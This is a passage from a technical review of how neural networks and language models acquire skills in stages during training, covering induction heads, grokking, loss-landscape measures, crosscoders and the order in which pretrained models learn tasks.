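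The cube's shape may explain some of this asymmetry. No two corners are more than three moves apart, so a sequence of five potions always ends at a stone that one or three moves would have reached. A longer sequence therefore doesn't necessarily need a proportionally longer calculation. Saha and colleagues also analysed only runs that reached near-perfect accuracy within 1,000 passes through the training data. The network never succeeded at decomposition with some training settings, so the delays in successful runs may understate how hard the task was.

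They also froze individual layers partway through training, in the version with the missing potions. When they froze a transformer layer soon after the network had learned to choose among the eight stones, the remaining stages came much later or not at all. Freezing the same layer long afterwards had little effect. The remaining stages therefore required further changes throughout the network, but this doesn't show whether those stages built on the earlier skill. Testing that would require removing the earlier skill while leaving the layers free to change.

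### New combinations of familiar concepts

Success on combinations a network never saw in training is better evidence that it reuses simpler skills. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, tested this with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The images showed circles or triangles, red or blue, large or small, and the training data contained only four of the eight combinations.

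The models first learned the four training combinations, then new ones that differed from a training combination in one property, and finally the one that differed in two, the small blue triangle. They could draw that triangle only after about 40 passes through the data. Its score, the product of the probabilities for shape, colour and size, rose suddenly, while the average of those probabilities rose more smoothly. Colour was the last of the three properties to improve.

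Okawa and colleagues offered a simple model of this. If a network has a chance p of acquiring each of n separate skills at every step, and never forgets one, the chance that it has them all after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1, this reaches 50% after about 7 steps for one skill, 15 for three, 26 for ten and 48 for a hundred. Complex combinations come later, but the delay grows slowly with the number of parts. Like the lookup table for addition, the formula explains the timing without assuming that learning one skill helps the model learn another, in this case shape, colour or size. However, the model must combine all three to draw a combination absent from the training data.

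That didn't always work. With a different choice of four training combinations, the models drew triangles when asked for certain circles, and further training on a missing combination didn't fix the problem. With photographs of faces, the order was broadly similar, but one new combination came before some of the training ones, apparently because of an imbalance between men and women in the data.

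### Grammars with hidden levels

Sentences have parts within parts, so learning them gives a network more opportunity to build one skill on another. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* reports that diffusion models trained on artificial grammars and on real data learn local patterns first and global coherence later. Similarly, in tasks where the next symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding ones, networks partway through training behave roughly as if they used fewer of those symbols, according to work cited in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026).

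In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) calculated in advance what the loss should be at each stage. The sentences come from a grammar with three levels of rules. A hidden symbol at the top expands into two or three symbols, and each of these expands again, until the visible symbols are reached at the bottom. The transformer sees all of a sentence except the last symbol, which it must predict. Guessing uniformly among the eight possible symbols gives a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08.

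Suppose the network uses only the two symbols before the gap. Both might belong to the same group as the missing symbol, making it a group of three, or only the second might, making it a pair. Parley calculated a loss of about 1.21 for a network that can't distinguish these cases. If the network can identify the group as a group of three, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Using the higher levels reduces it further. The transformer's loss had plateaus close to the calculated values.

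Probes connected the plateaus to the hidden symbols. The loss reached 0.69 when the symbol behind the preceding group became readable, which would help the network tell where the last group begins. Symbols covering longer stretches of the sentence became readable at later stages. Early in training, only the first few layers contributed to the prediction. In the fully trained networks with 6 or 12 layers, the highest-level symbol was readable from about the middle onwards, and the second half of the network refined the prediction.

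Parley also trained a three-layer network on sentences made entirely of groups of three. The loss expected at the first stage was already attainable from layer 1, the second from layer 2, and the third from layer 3, as one would expect if each layer combined the symbols from the previous layer. There are about 10¹⁶ such sentences, far too many to memorise. But lower-level patterns are also more strongly correlated with the missing symbol, so a network would probably learn them first even if they didn't help with the higher levels. Parley's probes record when each symbol becomes readable, but no experiment removed a lower-level symbol to see whether the higher ones would still form.

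### From small tasks to large language models

Experiments on small tasks can show that something is possible. A single network that computes carries while its loss is flat refutes the idea that networks learn nothing useful on a plateau. But these experiments can't show how often this happens in language models, where learning an intermediate skill can affect the loss differently. In a network trained only on 16-bit sums, computing carries does little to lower the loss until the network can use them. Ordinary text also contains short sums, worked examples and explanations of carrying, so a language model can lower its loss by learning the parts separately, and a feature that barely affects the small network's loss might have a large effect on the language model's.

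Some of the findings also hold in language models. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* reports that in Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, internal activity at different positions became nearly parallel within a few training steps, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and fell to 0.43 by step 600. These models also repeated themselves early in training. The results support the account of how transformers behave at the start of training, but they don't identify any component skills.

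Baherwani and colleagues came closer to doing so. They took Pythia checkpoints from just before and just after a model learned a simple skill, such as continuing a repeated sequence. They then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, choosing the heads that helped most when copied individually. With these patterns, the earlier checkpoint could do most of what the later one could, so it already had most of what the skill required apart from the attention patterns. They tested only simple skills and models with at most 410 million parameters. Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so researchers can't supply one from the start of training as they can in a small task.

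Probes are no more reliable in larger models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes can detect carries in the activity of language models doing addition, but that shifting the activity along the probe's direction doesn't change the carry correctly.

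## Circuits watched while they form

Researchers understand a few circuits well enough to follow each part through training, or to supply some parts from the start and see how the rest develop. They have studied the induction head most, which lets a language model repeat a pattern from earlier in the text.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a story has already mentioned the Dursleys, a name the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "leys". When "Durs" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "leys". More generally, given "A B ... A", it predicts B.

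The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. At every token, the earlier head attends to the token before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of "leys" then holds both its own identity and that of the preceding token, "urs". The later head compares the current token, the second "urs", with these records of preceding tokens. It finds a match at "leys", attends there and copies "leys" to the output. Strictly speaking, only the later head is the induction head, and the earlier one is a previous-token head.

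The same steps work for any pair of tokens, even if the two never appeared together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore identifies induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form the circuit, because its heads have no record of what came before each earlier token.

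### The phase change in language models

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. In models with at least two layers, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed about the same. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a passage as early on. Induction heads formed in the same interval, and the change was large enough to show as a bump in the overall loss curve.

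The new skill also caused new mistakes. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The models became worse at predicting "Potter" there during the phase change, as one would expect if they had begun to copy the word that followed "Mrs" earlier.

To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, the researchers changed the architecture. Each token has a key, a list of numbers that attention heads compare with the current token. In the modified models, the key at position j became a mixture of the token's own key and its predecessor's:

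k_j ← σ(α)k_j + (1 − σ(α))k_(j−1),

where σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns. This provides the previous-token half of the circuit without a separate head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The need to build a previous-token head had apparently been holding induction back, so this is evidence of dependence and not only of order.

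Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from small trained models. In models with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The researchers didn't run this test on the largest models and had only 15 checkpoints for them, so the argument there relies mainly on timing. Some other development, such as a general ability to pass information between layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

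Although the difference stays steady after the phase change, the way the models achieve it may still change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, cites work by Yin and Steinhardt in which some induction heads turn into "function vector" heads. These heads represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, and they come to account for most of a model's ability to learn from such examples. Induction may therefore be a step toward a more abstract skill, but the change in these heads doesn't show that a model has to learn induction first.

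### Why parts that need each other produce a plateau

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the circuit in a smaller task that let them control its parts. A two-layer transformer received images of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. It had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them didn't help. The network soon learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed there for a long time, then rose suddenly to 99.99%.

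The researchers explain such a plateau with a model whose output is the product of three quantities, one for each part of a circuit. If the quantities are single numbers a, b and c, and the correct output is 1, gradient descent gives

da/dt = bc(1 − abc),

with matching equations for b and c. If b and c are both 0.1, the push on a is only about 1% as strong as it would be with both complete. When all three start at 0.1, the output starts at 0.001. It takes about 8 units of time to reach 10% of its target and only 2 more to reach 90%. The plateau occurs because each part weakens the signal for the others, as in the linear network with two layers, and a third part makes the delay longer.

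Supplying parts in advance shortens or removes the delay. If c is complete from the start, the output reaches half its target after 2.3 units of time instead of 9.1. If b and c are both complete, it takes 0.6 units, and there is no plateau because a grows fastest at the beginning.

Singh and colleagues tested this by holding some of the transformer's internal activity at the correct values throughout training, a method they call clamping. They used a network with only one head in its second layer for these tests.

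| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 steps |
| The previous-token attention pattern | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a fall over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 steps |
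| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth |

The circuit therefore has three interacting parts: the previous-token head, the matching step and the copying step. Earlier accounts had mostly overlooked copying because it seemed easy. In the experiments, using more characters slowed matching but not copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the sudden improvement, so the overall loss curve alone would not have shown that the causes were different.

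These experiments show that each part makes the others faster to learn. But the parts mostly develop together, and the network doesn't fully master any of them first. The skill it did learn first, choosing one of the two labels in the sequence, may have contributed nothing to the circuit, since the clamping tests didn't examine it.

Ablation, which tests part of a network by removing it, can understate that part's importance when other parts do the same job. The full network had eight heads in its second layer, several of which learned induction. Its accuracy was about 98% with only the strongest head left in place, and about the same with only that head removed. Someone who ran only the second test might conclude that the head hardly mattered. Networks trained with just one of the eight heads also learned the task, but more slowly, so the extra heads sped up training even though the finished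 network could do without them.

### Grammatical attention in BERT

Researchers can test whether an internal structure matters for learning in models of ordinary text by encouraging or suppressing it during training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to link grammatically related words, a pattern the researchers call syntactic attention structure. In "the bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head may link "nests" to "ugly" and another may link "nests" to "builds".

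In each of three training runs from different random starting points, the model's loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Grammatical attention appeared abruptly at the start of this drop. Soon afterwards, the model improved on BLiMP, which tests whether it assigns a higher probability to the correct one of two nearly identical sentences.

To change this development, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table gives the average results after 100,000 steps, and its loss figures exclude the added term.

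| Grammatical attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training also prevented the abrupt improvement in grammar. This supports the claim that grammatical ability depends on grammatical attention, and it is stronger evidence than an ablation after training because the model had a chance to learn grammar another way. However, 67% accuracy is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the model learned a good deal of grammar without the structure. The penalty may also have hurt the model in unrelated ways, since it discouraged the model from using words that are often the best clues to the missing word.

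The effect of suppressing grammatical attention early in training depended on when the suppression stopped. When the researchers suppressed it from the beginning, the loss dropped early, at around 6,000 steps. They attribute this drop to an alternative strategy that normally loses out to grammatical attention. This strategy may treat the sentence more like an unordered collection of words. When they stopped the suppression at 3,000 steps, before the drop, grammatical attention appeared sooner and more strongly than in a model trained without suppression, and the final loss was slightly lower. When they stopped after the drop, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never happened. Stopping during the drop gave the worst results.

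Grammatical attention therefore seems to help with grammar but to interfere with other useful learning if it develops too early. Delaying it helped only slightly, and the benefit was no longer statistically significant after longer training. Encouraging it throughout training did not improve BLiMP accuracy and made the model much worse at predicting words. A structure that helps a model learn a later skill won't necessarily help more if it is stronger or forms earlier.

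### Grokking and measures of progress

An early strategy can also hide a better one that is already developing. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, the answer to 100 + 20 is 7. The network trained repeatedly on the same 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

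The network quickly learned to answer all of its training pairs but did badly on unseen pairs for about 10,000 passes through the data. Then its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This late and sudden generalisation is known as grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It represents numbers as positions on a circle, much like the hours on a clock, and adds them by combining rotations. It does this at several speeds of rotation at once and scores each possible answer c by a weighted sum of

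cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every one of these cosines is 1 if c is the correct answer. A single slow rotation, with k = 1, would give the neighbouring answers a score of 0.998, which is hardly any lower. With all five speeds weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

Once the researchers knew the five key frequencies, they could look for the rotation method at earlier checkpoints, using two measures. The restricted loss is the loss when the output contains only those frequencies, and it falls as the rotation method begins to work. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. It rises as the network relies less on memorised answers and more on rotation.

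These measures divide training into three phases. The network memorised its training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation circuit formed, although the ordinary loss stayed flat on both training and unseen pairs. Over the next 4,600 passes, the network lost its memorised answers, and the loss on unseen pairs finally dropped. The likely cause is weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step. The rotation method needs smaller parameters than memorising, so weight decay favours it even when both methods answer every training pair correctly. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked.

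Memorisation came first here, but the network doesn't seem to have needed it in order to generalise. When the researchers provided enough training pairs, the loss on training and unseen pairs fell at the same time, with no separate memorising period. Language models may also behave differently, because pretraining uses much more data and repeats it far less. Barez and colleagues warn that nobody has shown that the numerical findings about grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

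### Stages in the shape of the loss

Unlike the restricted and excluded losses, the local learning coefficient can be calculated without already knowing the final circuit. It measures how freely the parameters can change without making the loss much worse.

Consider a loss with two parameters, x and y. If the loss is x² + y², its landscape is a bowl, and the region where the loss is below some small number ε is a circle with area πε. If the loss is just x², the landscape is a trough, because y has no effect, and the width of the low region is proportional to √ε. Halving ε thus shrinks the low region by 50% in the bowl but only by 29% in the trough. In general, the volume of the low region is approximately proportional to

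ε^λ,

where λ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the bowl and 1/2 for the trough. A lower value means that more changes to the parameters leave the loss almost the same, and researchers often treat it as a sign of a simpler solution. They can't measure the volume directly in a network with millions of parameters, so they estimate λ by making random changes near a checkpoint and recording how much the loss rises. The definition strictly applies only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in training hasn't yet reached.

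Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked an estimate of this quantity over the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly stopped changing, then looked for changes in the model's predictions and attention heads within each stage.

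| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows another |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use word order and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

This order suggests how a model trained on ordinary text might reach induction more easily than a network trained only on a copying task. Knowing the previous token as well as the current one helps predict the third token of a common sequence, so previous-token attention may lower the loss before any induction head exists. In the second stage, some heads did begin to attend more to previous tokens, and the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to exchange information before their attention patterns showed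 it. But this explanation remains a plausible guess, because the researchers didn't test whether induction would take longer if the model were prevented from learning common sequences.

Other training runs divided into similar stages. The unexplained fifth stage could mean that the researchers' tests missed a change in the model, or that the coefficient can change without any notable development. Hoogland and colleagues also expect the coefficient to reveal only large changes, so a small component skill could develop without producing a boundary between stages. They haven't shown that changes in the coefficient cause changes in behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have so far matched the stages to known events only after training and haven't used the coefficient to predict a transition.

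The coefficient fell during the third stage, which suggests that the model became simpler while it formed previous-token heads. The theory in which training moves from one saddle point to the next doesn't account for this, because it describes solutions that become steadily more complex.

### Which heads and which data matter, and when

A single coefficient for the whole network can't identify the parts that are changing. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), Wang, Baker and colleagues made small random changes to each of the 16 attention heads in the same small model, one at a time. They compared how the changes affected the overall loss with how they affected the prediction of a particular token. If changes that harm the model overall also tend to harm the prediction, the head probably supports it, and if they tend to improve the prediction, the head probably works against it. The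 researchers call the number that measures this relationship a susceptibility.

Every token in its context then has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The researchers mapped the tokens, placing those with similar values close together. After 900 steps, different kinds of token were still largely mixed. Repeated patterns separated from the rest as the induction circuit formed. The researchers also found a group they hadn't been looking for, made up of spaces and line breaks, and traced it to parts of the network that count spaces.

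The method can find structure that no one chose in advance, and its maps looked similar for four separately trained models. But specialisation between heads accounts for only a small part of the measured variation. At the end of training, 95% of the variation came from whether the heads on average supported or opposed a token.

A related method compares training examples instead of heads. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), measures how giving one example more weight would change the loss on another. This influence can switch between helpful and harmful during training. In a linear network that learns the properties of animals and plants, the example of a dog at first helps the network learn about a sparrow, because both are animals. Later it hurts, because the network is learning to separate mammals from birds. The researchers confirmed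 this by retraining without the dog. When they removed it for only part of training, the effect was greatest during the period when its measured influence was highest.

This is compatible with the earlier result that such a network can learn the broad and fine distinctions independently. The dog and sparrow examples affect each other because both contribute to the same distinctions.

In the Pythia language models, repeated patterns began to influence each other after about 128 steps. The influence grew until around step 30,000 and then declined. When Lee and colleagues gave such patterns extra weight, induction heads formed faster, and the speedup was much larger if they did this as the circuit was beginning to form rather than earlier. The interaction between the circuit's parts would explain this, since practice at copying provides little useful signal until matching has begun to work,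 but other changes in the model over the same period could too.

### Features across checkpoints

Most of these studies start from a known circuit and trace it back through training. This is a poor way to find circuits that help later ones form but disappear before training ends, because researchers wouldn't know to look for them.

Crosscoders are designed to compare features at different points in training. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that represents something specific, such as a plural noun. The same information can take a different form at each checkpoint, so researchers can't simply compare the raw activity. A crosscoder learns one shared list of features and how each feature appears in the activity of each checkpoint. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret.

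In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders with about 16,000 features on checkpoints of three roughly billion-parameter language models. To find out which features mattered for grammar, they estimated how removing each one would affect the choice between a correct and an incorrect verb, such as "are" and "is" after a plural noun. They compared the size of this effect across checkpoints.

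In the Pythia model, accuracy on these choices rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. The important features at first detected particular pieces of words, and later ones detected broader categories. One feature responded to "-ans", as in "vans", and 53% of its combined effect across three checkpoints came at 1 billion tokens, 33% at 4 billion and 15% at 286 billion. The shares for a feature that detected plural nouns for people were 2%, 68% and 30%. A preposition detector had 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint, long after accuracy had levelled off. The way a model produces its answers can therefore change substantially while its score stays steady.

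In BLOOM, a multilingual model, many early features worked in only one language. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of the features that mattered most for grammar at the end of training than at the start, although the overlap dipped in between. Hindi and Arabic shared less with the other languages. Barez and colleagues report that Ge and colleagues, in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also found that features for individual tokens and surface patterns form before more abstract ones.

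Bayazit and colleagues describe these changes as models building higher-level abstractions. But a general plural detector may replace a detector for "-ans" without developing from it. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to suppress the early feature during training, as Chen and colleagues did with grammatical attention.

Crosscoders can also miss features. Bayazit and colleagues analysed only the middle layer of each model, so a feature that developed elsewhere could seem to appear suddenly when it reached that layer. They used some judgement to name the features, based on the text that activated each one most strongly. Many features from early checkpoints had no clear meaning, so the apparent shift from simple to abstract features may not account for early features that were important but hard for people to recognise.

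## The order in which language models acquire skills in pretraining

Studies of circuits follow a few mechanisms closely. Researchers can instead give many small tests to the published checkpoints of several language models and record when each model first passes each test. If models trained separately on different text learn to pass the tests in much the same order, something about the tasks or language itself probably determines that order.

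### The implicit curriculum

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu and colleagues describe the implicit curriculum hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, models learn skills in a stable order, with component skills before the composites built from them, even though nobody arranges pretraining text from easy to hard.

The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word and naming a country's capital. They then chained simple tasks into 38 composite ones. For example, one composite task turns "run" into "RUNNING" by combining putting a verb into its "-ing" form ("run" to "running") with capitalising ("b" to "B"). Only an exact answer counts as correct. If a model passed 80% accuracy on capitalising after 40 billion tokens of training, on "-ing" forms after 80 billion and on the composite after 120 billion, the order would fit the hypothesis.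 If the model passed 80% on the composite after 60 billion tokens, before the "-ing" forms, the order would not fit.

The models come from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia) and have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues write that they tested nine models, but their main table lists ten, including a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model missing from the text. They tested about 20 checkpoints per model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. They report a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart.

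Copying came first in all the models. Switching between upper and lower case and answering simple questions about a passage also came early, followed by plurals and verb forms, then translation, and finally multi-step arithmetic and most of the composites. The rank correlation between two models is 1 if they learn the tasks in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

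A model's size seems to affect the order in which it acquires skills at least as much as its family does. The order for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 was closer to that of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia (0.92) than to that of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 (0.72), even though the Pythia models were trained on different text.

The evidence on composites is more mixed. The composite emerged no earlier than its components in 54 of 76 cases, before one of them in 19, and before both in 3. The paper doesn't explain why there are only 76 cases, when 38 composites in nine or ten models would give more than 300. If a composite and its two components emerged in random order with no ties, the composite would be last a third of the time, so 54 out of 76 (71%) is well above chance. It is also well below the 100% that would be expected if each test measured exactly the component that the composite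 uses.

Some of the component tests clearly don't match the steps they are supposed to represent in the composite tasks. The capitalisation test uses single letters, while "RUNNING" requires capitalising a whole word. All three cases in which a composite beat both its components involve giving a first letter. The test of that component uses phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", where the answer is "t", while the composites ask for the first letter of a single word. The component test may therefore have been harder than the corresponding step in the composite.

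### What the agreement between models means

The agreement depends on what counts as having learned a task. The table compares four definitions, using the nine models named in the text.

| A model has learned a task when it reaches | Mean rank correlation | Lowest for any pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 50% of its own best score on the task | 0.53 | 0.09 |
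| 80% of its own best score on the task | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Liu and colleagues prefer the fixed thresholds because a weak model can reach half of its own best score without being able to do the task. Outliers can also distort relative thresholds. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) reports that he defined emergence as reaching half of a run's maximum until a single outlier late in the training of one Pythia model skewed the result.

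But fixed thresholds make agreement easier to get, because they put tasks that nearly every model can do near the front and leave tasks that a model never learns tied for last. If two models agreed only on which half of the tasks is easier, and learned the tasks within each half in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still average 0.75. If they agreed only on three equal groups (easy, medium and hard), it would average 0.89. A correlation of 0.81 is therefore good evidence that models broadly agree on which tasks are easy, but it is little evidence about whether "-ing" forms come before "RUNNING".

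Widely spaced checkpoints also bias the results towards the hypothesis, because a composite skill that emerges at the same checkpoint as its components counts as "no earlier". A model could learn the composite 15 billion tokens before a component, and the two would still be recorded as a tie. This affects early skills the most. Induction heads, for example, would probably form before the first or second checkpoint, judging by the models that Olsson and colleagues studied.

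*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines when OLMo-2 models learn three parts of a mechanism for labelling new items from labelled examples: copying a label that appears repeatedly, holding back when no label repeats, and looking up the label of the right class. The 1-billion-parameter model could already copy at the first checkpoint tested and learned to hold back between 315 and 839 billion tokens, but it never learned to look up the right label. The 7-billion-parameter model could already copy and hold back at 42 billion tokens, so its checkpoints can't show which it learned first.

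Even if models always learned simpler tasks before the composite tasks that combine them, with no ties, this would not show that the composite tasks depend on the simpler ones, because almost any learner would learn a composite task last. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reuses these tasks but changes what a model learns before it sees ordinary text, so it belongs with the experiments on teaching order.

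### Filling in a missing curve

Liu and colleagues also asked whether tasks that produce similar activity inside a model develop in similar ways. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity just before its answer, using only prompts that it answered correctly. They then hid the accuracy curve of one composite task and reconstructed it from the curves of the others:

â(t) = w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + … + wₙaₙ(t),

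where aⱼ(t) is the accuracy on task j at checkpoint t. The weights depend only on how similar the tasks' internal activity is, and they stay the same throughout training.

Across 26 composite tasks, the average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. R² is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it measures whether the predicted curve rises and levels off at the right times, but not whether it is at the right height. A prediction that was always 20 percentage points too high would still have an R² of 1. Most accuracy curves rise during training, so even an unrelated task's curve might have a fairly high R².

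The size of the errors is more informative. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, predictions based on all the other tasks were off by 7 percentage points on average, while predictions from simple tasks alone were off by 21. Using only simple tasks increased the errors in every model, although R² fell only modestly in most and rose in two. The simple tasks thus predicted reasonably well when a model would improve at a composite task, but not how well it would perform. Chaining two steps seems to add a difficulty that tests of the separate steps don't capture.

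The method can save researchers from testing every task at every checkpoint. But it can't predict performance at later checkpoints, because it requires the other tasks' scores from the same checkpoint and a model that already solves some of the composite task's problems.

### From word frequency to longer sequences

Broad changes in a model's predictions are easier to compare than individual skills. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined the probabilities that models gave to about 78,000 words in sentences absent from their training data, using 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models included transformers and two architectures, Mamba and RWKV, that carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using standard attention.

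At each checkpoint, they tried to reproduce the model's predictions from three simple quantities. The first is how common a word is overall. The second is the word's 5-gram probability, which estimates how often it follows the previous four words in a large collection of text. The third is how close the word's meaning is to that of the words before it, so "pilot" scores well in a sentence about aeroplanes.

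All the models went through three phases. At first, their predictions increasingly followed word frequency, until the three quantities together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the log-probabilities. Next, the influence of frequency fell and that of the 5-gram probability grew. Finally, the changes slowed. The predictions' match with single-word frequencies peaked first, followed by the match with pairs, then triples, and so on. Larger models moved further from the short sequences than smaller ones did.

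The timing of the phases was less consistent than their order. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2 models, the larger one entered them later.

To separate the effect of architecture from that of data, Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model on the same text in the same order, six times each. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of any two of these models correlated at 0.93 or higher. The phases therefore probably come from the task of predicting text and have little to do with attention heads.

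Learning word frequencies is an easy way for a network that knows nothing about context to greatly reduce its loss. A language model would therefore probably learn them first even if they didn't help it learn anything else, just as the linear network learns strong patterns first. Models may also need simple word statistics to learn longer patterns, but they could learn in this order even if they didn't.

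Stable averages can also hide large differences in individual skills. Baherwani and colleagues compared Pythia runs and found that they differed in both whether and when they learned a skill. Some runs of the smaller models never learned to complete a repeated sequence, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Liu and colleagues report the order of skills from one run per model, so some of the disagreement between models may be due to chance.

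### Strategies that models later abandon

Language models can first learn a shortcut that contributes nothing to the skill they learn later. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, models tended to choose France because the training text mentions it more often. Later they tended to choose the country named first in the question, or the one named last. Some models finally learned to choose Brazil because of its area.

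To find out what caused these phases, the researchers trained small models (163 million parameters) on ordinary text mixed with different amounts of sentences that answer such comparisons correctly.

| Share of comparison sentences | What guided the model's choices |
|---|---|
| None or 0.01% | Frequency, then position |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then the correct answer from about step 2,500 |
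| 1% | Frequency, then the correct answer within the first 1,000 steps |

With enough relevant data, the models learned the comparison without going through the position phase. The frequency phase doesn't seem to be a necessary step either. When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned each country about equally often, the frequency phase became weaker and the correct answers came sooner. The frequency shortcut may even have delayed learning, but balanced text also gives the model more practice with rarely mentioned countries, which could explain the improvement by itself. The researchers acknowledge that selecting text this way also changes its subject matter.

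The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 models trained on ordinary text alone. On the question about area, the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never got beyond the position phase. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the comparison after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion.

An early score above chance can therefore be misleading. Larger countries tend to be mentioned more often, so a model that always chooses the more common name will get many questions about the larger country right. Asking for the smaller country exposes this shortcut. In 8 of the 9 comparisons that asked for the smaller value, name frequency still best predicted the 32-billion-parameter model's choices at its first checkpoint, even though choosing the more common name usually gave the wrong answer.

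Public checkpoints start too late to show much of this phase, so the researchers reran the first 1,000 steps of the smallest OLMo-2 model. They found that frequency was already the main influence within 200 steps for most of the nine comparisons.

### Mathematics and facts

Educators chose the order of school mathematics with prerequisites in mind. For *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) wrote 4,900 problems covering 44 skills from the US curriculum for kindergarten to eighth grade, and tested checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on them. According to Liu and colleagues, a later version of this work found that mathematical skills emerge in an order correlated with the curriculum.

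The curriculum puts prerequisites first, but it also generally puts easy material first. Across 23 finished language models, average accuracy was between 87% and 91% on material from kindergarten to third grade and 38% on eighth-grade material. A model that improved gradually on everything would cross a fixed accuracy threshold in roughly the school order, whether or not learning fractions helped it learn equations. Grade order doesn't match difficulty perfectly, since the finished models did much better on sixth-grade problems (78%) than on fifth-grade ones (59%).

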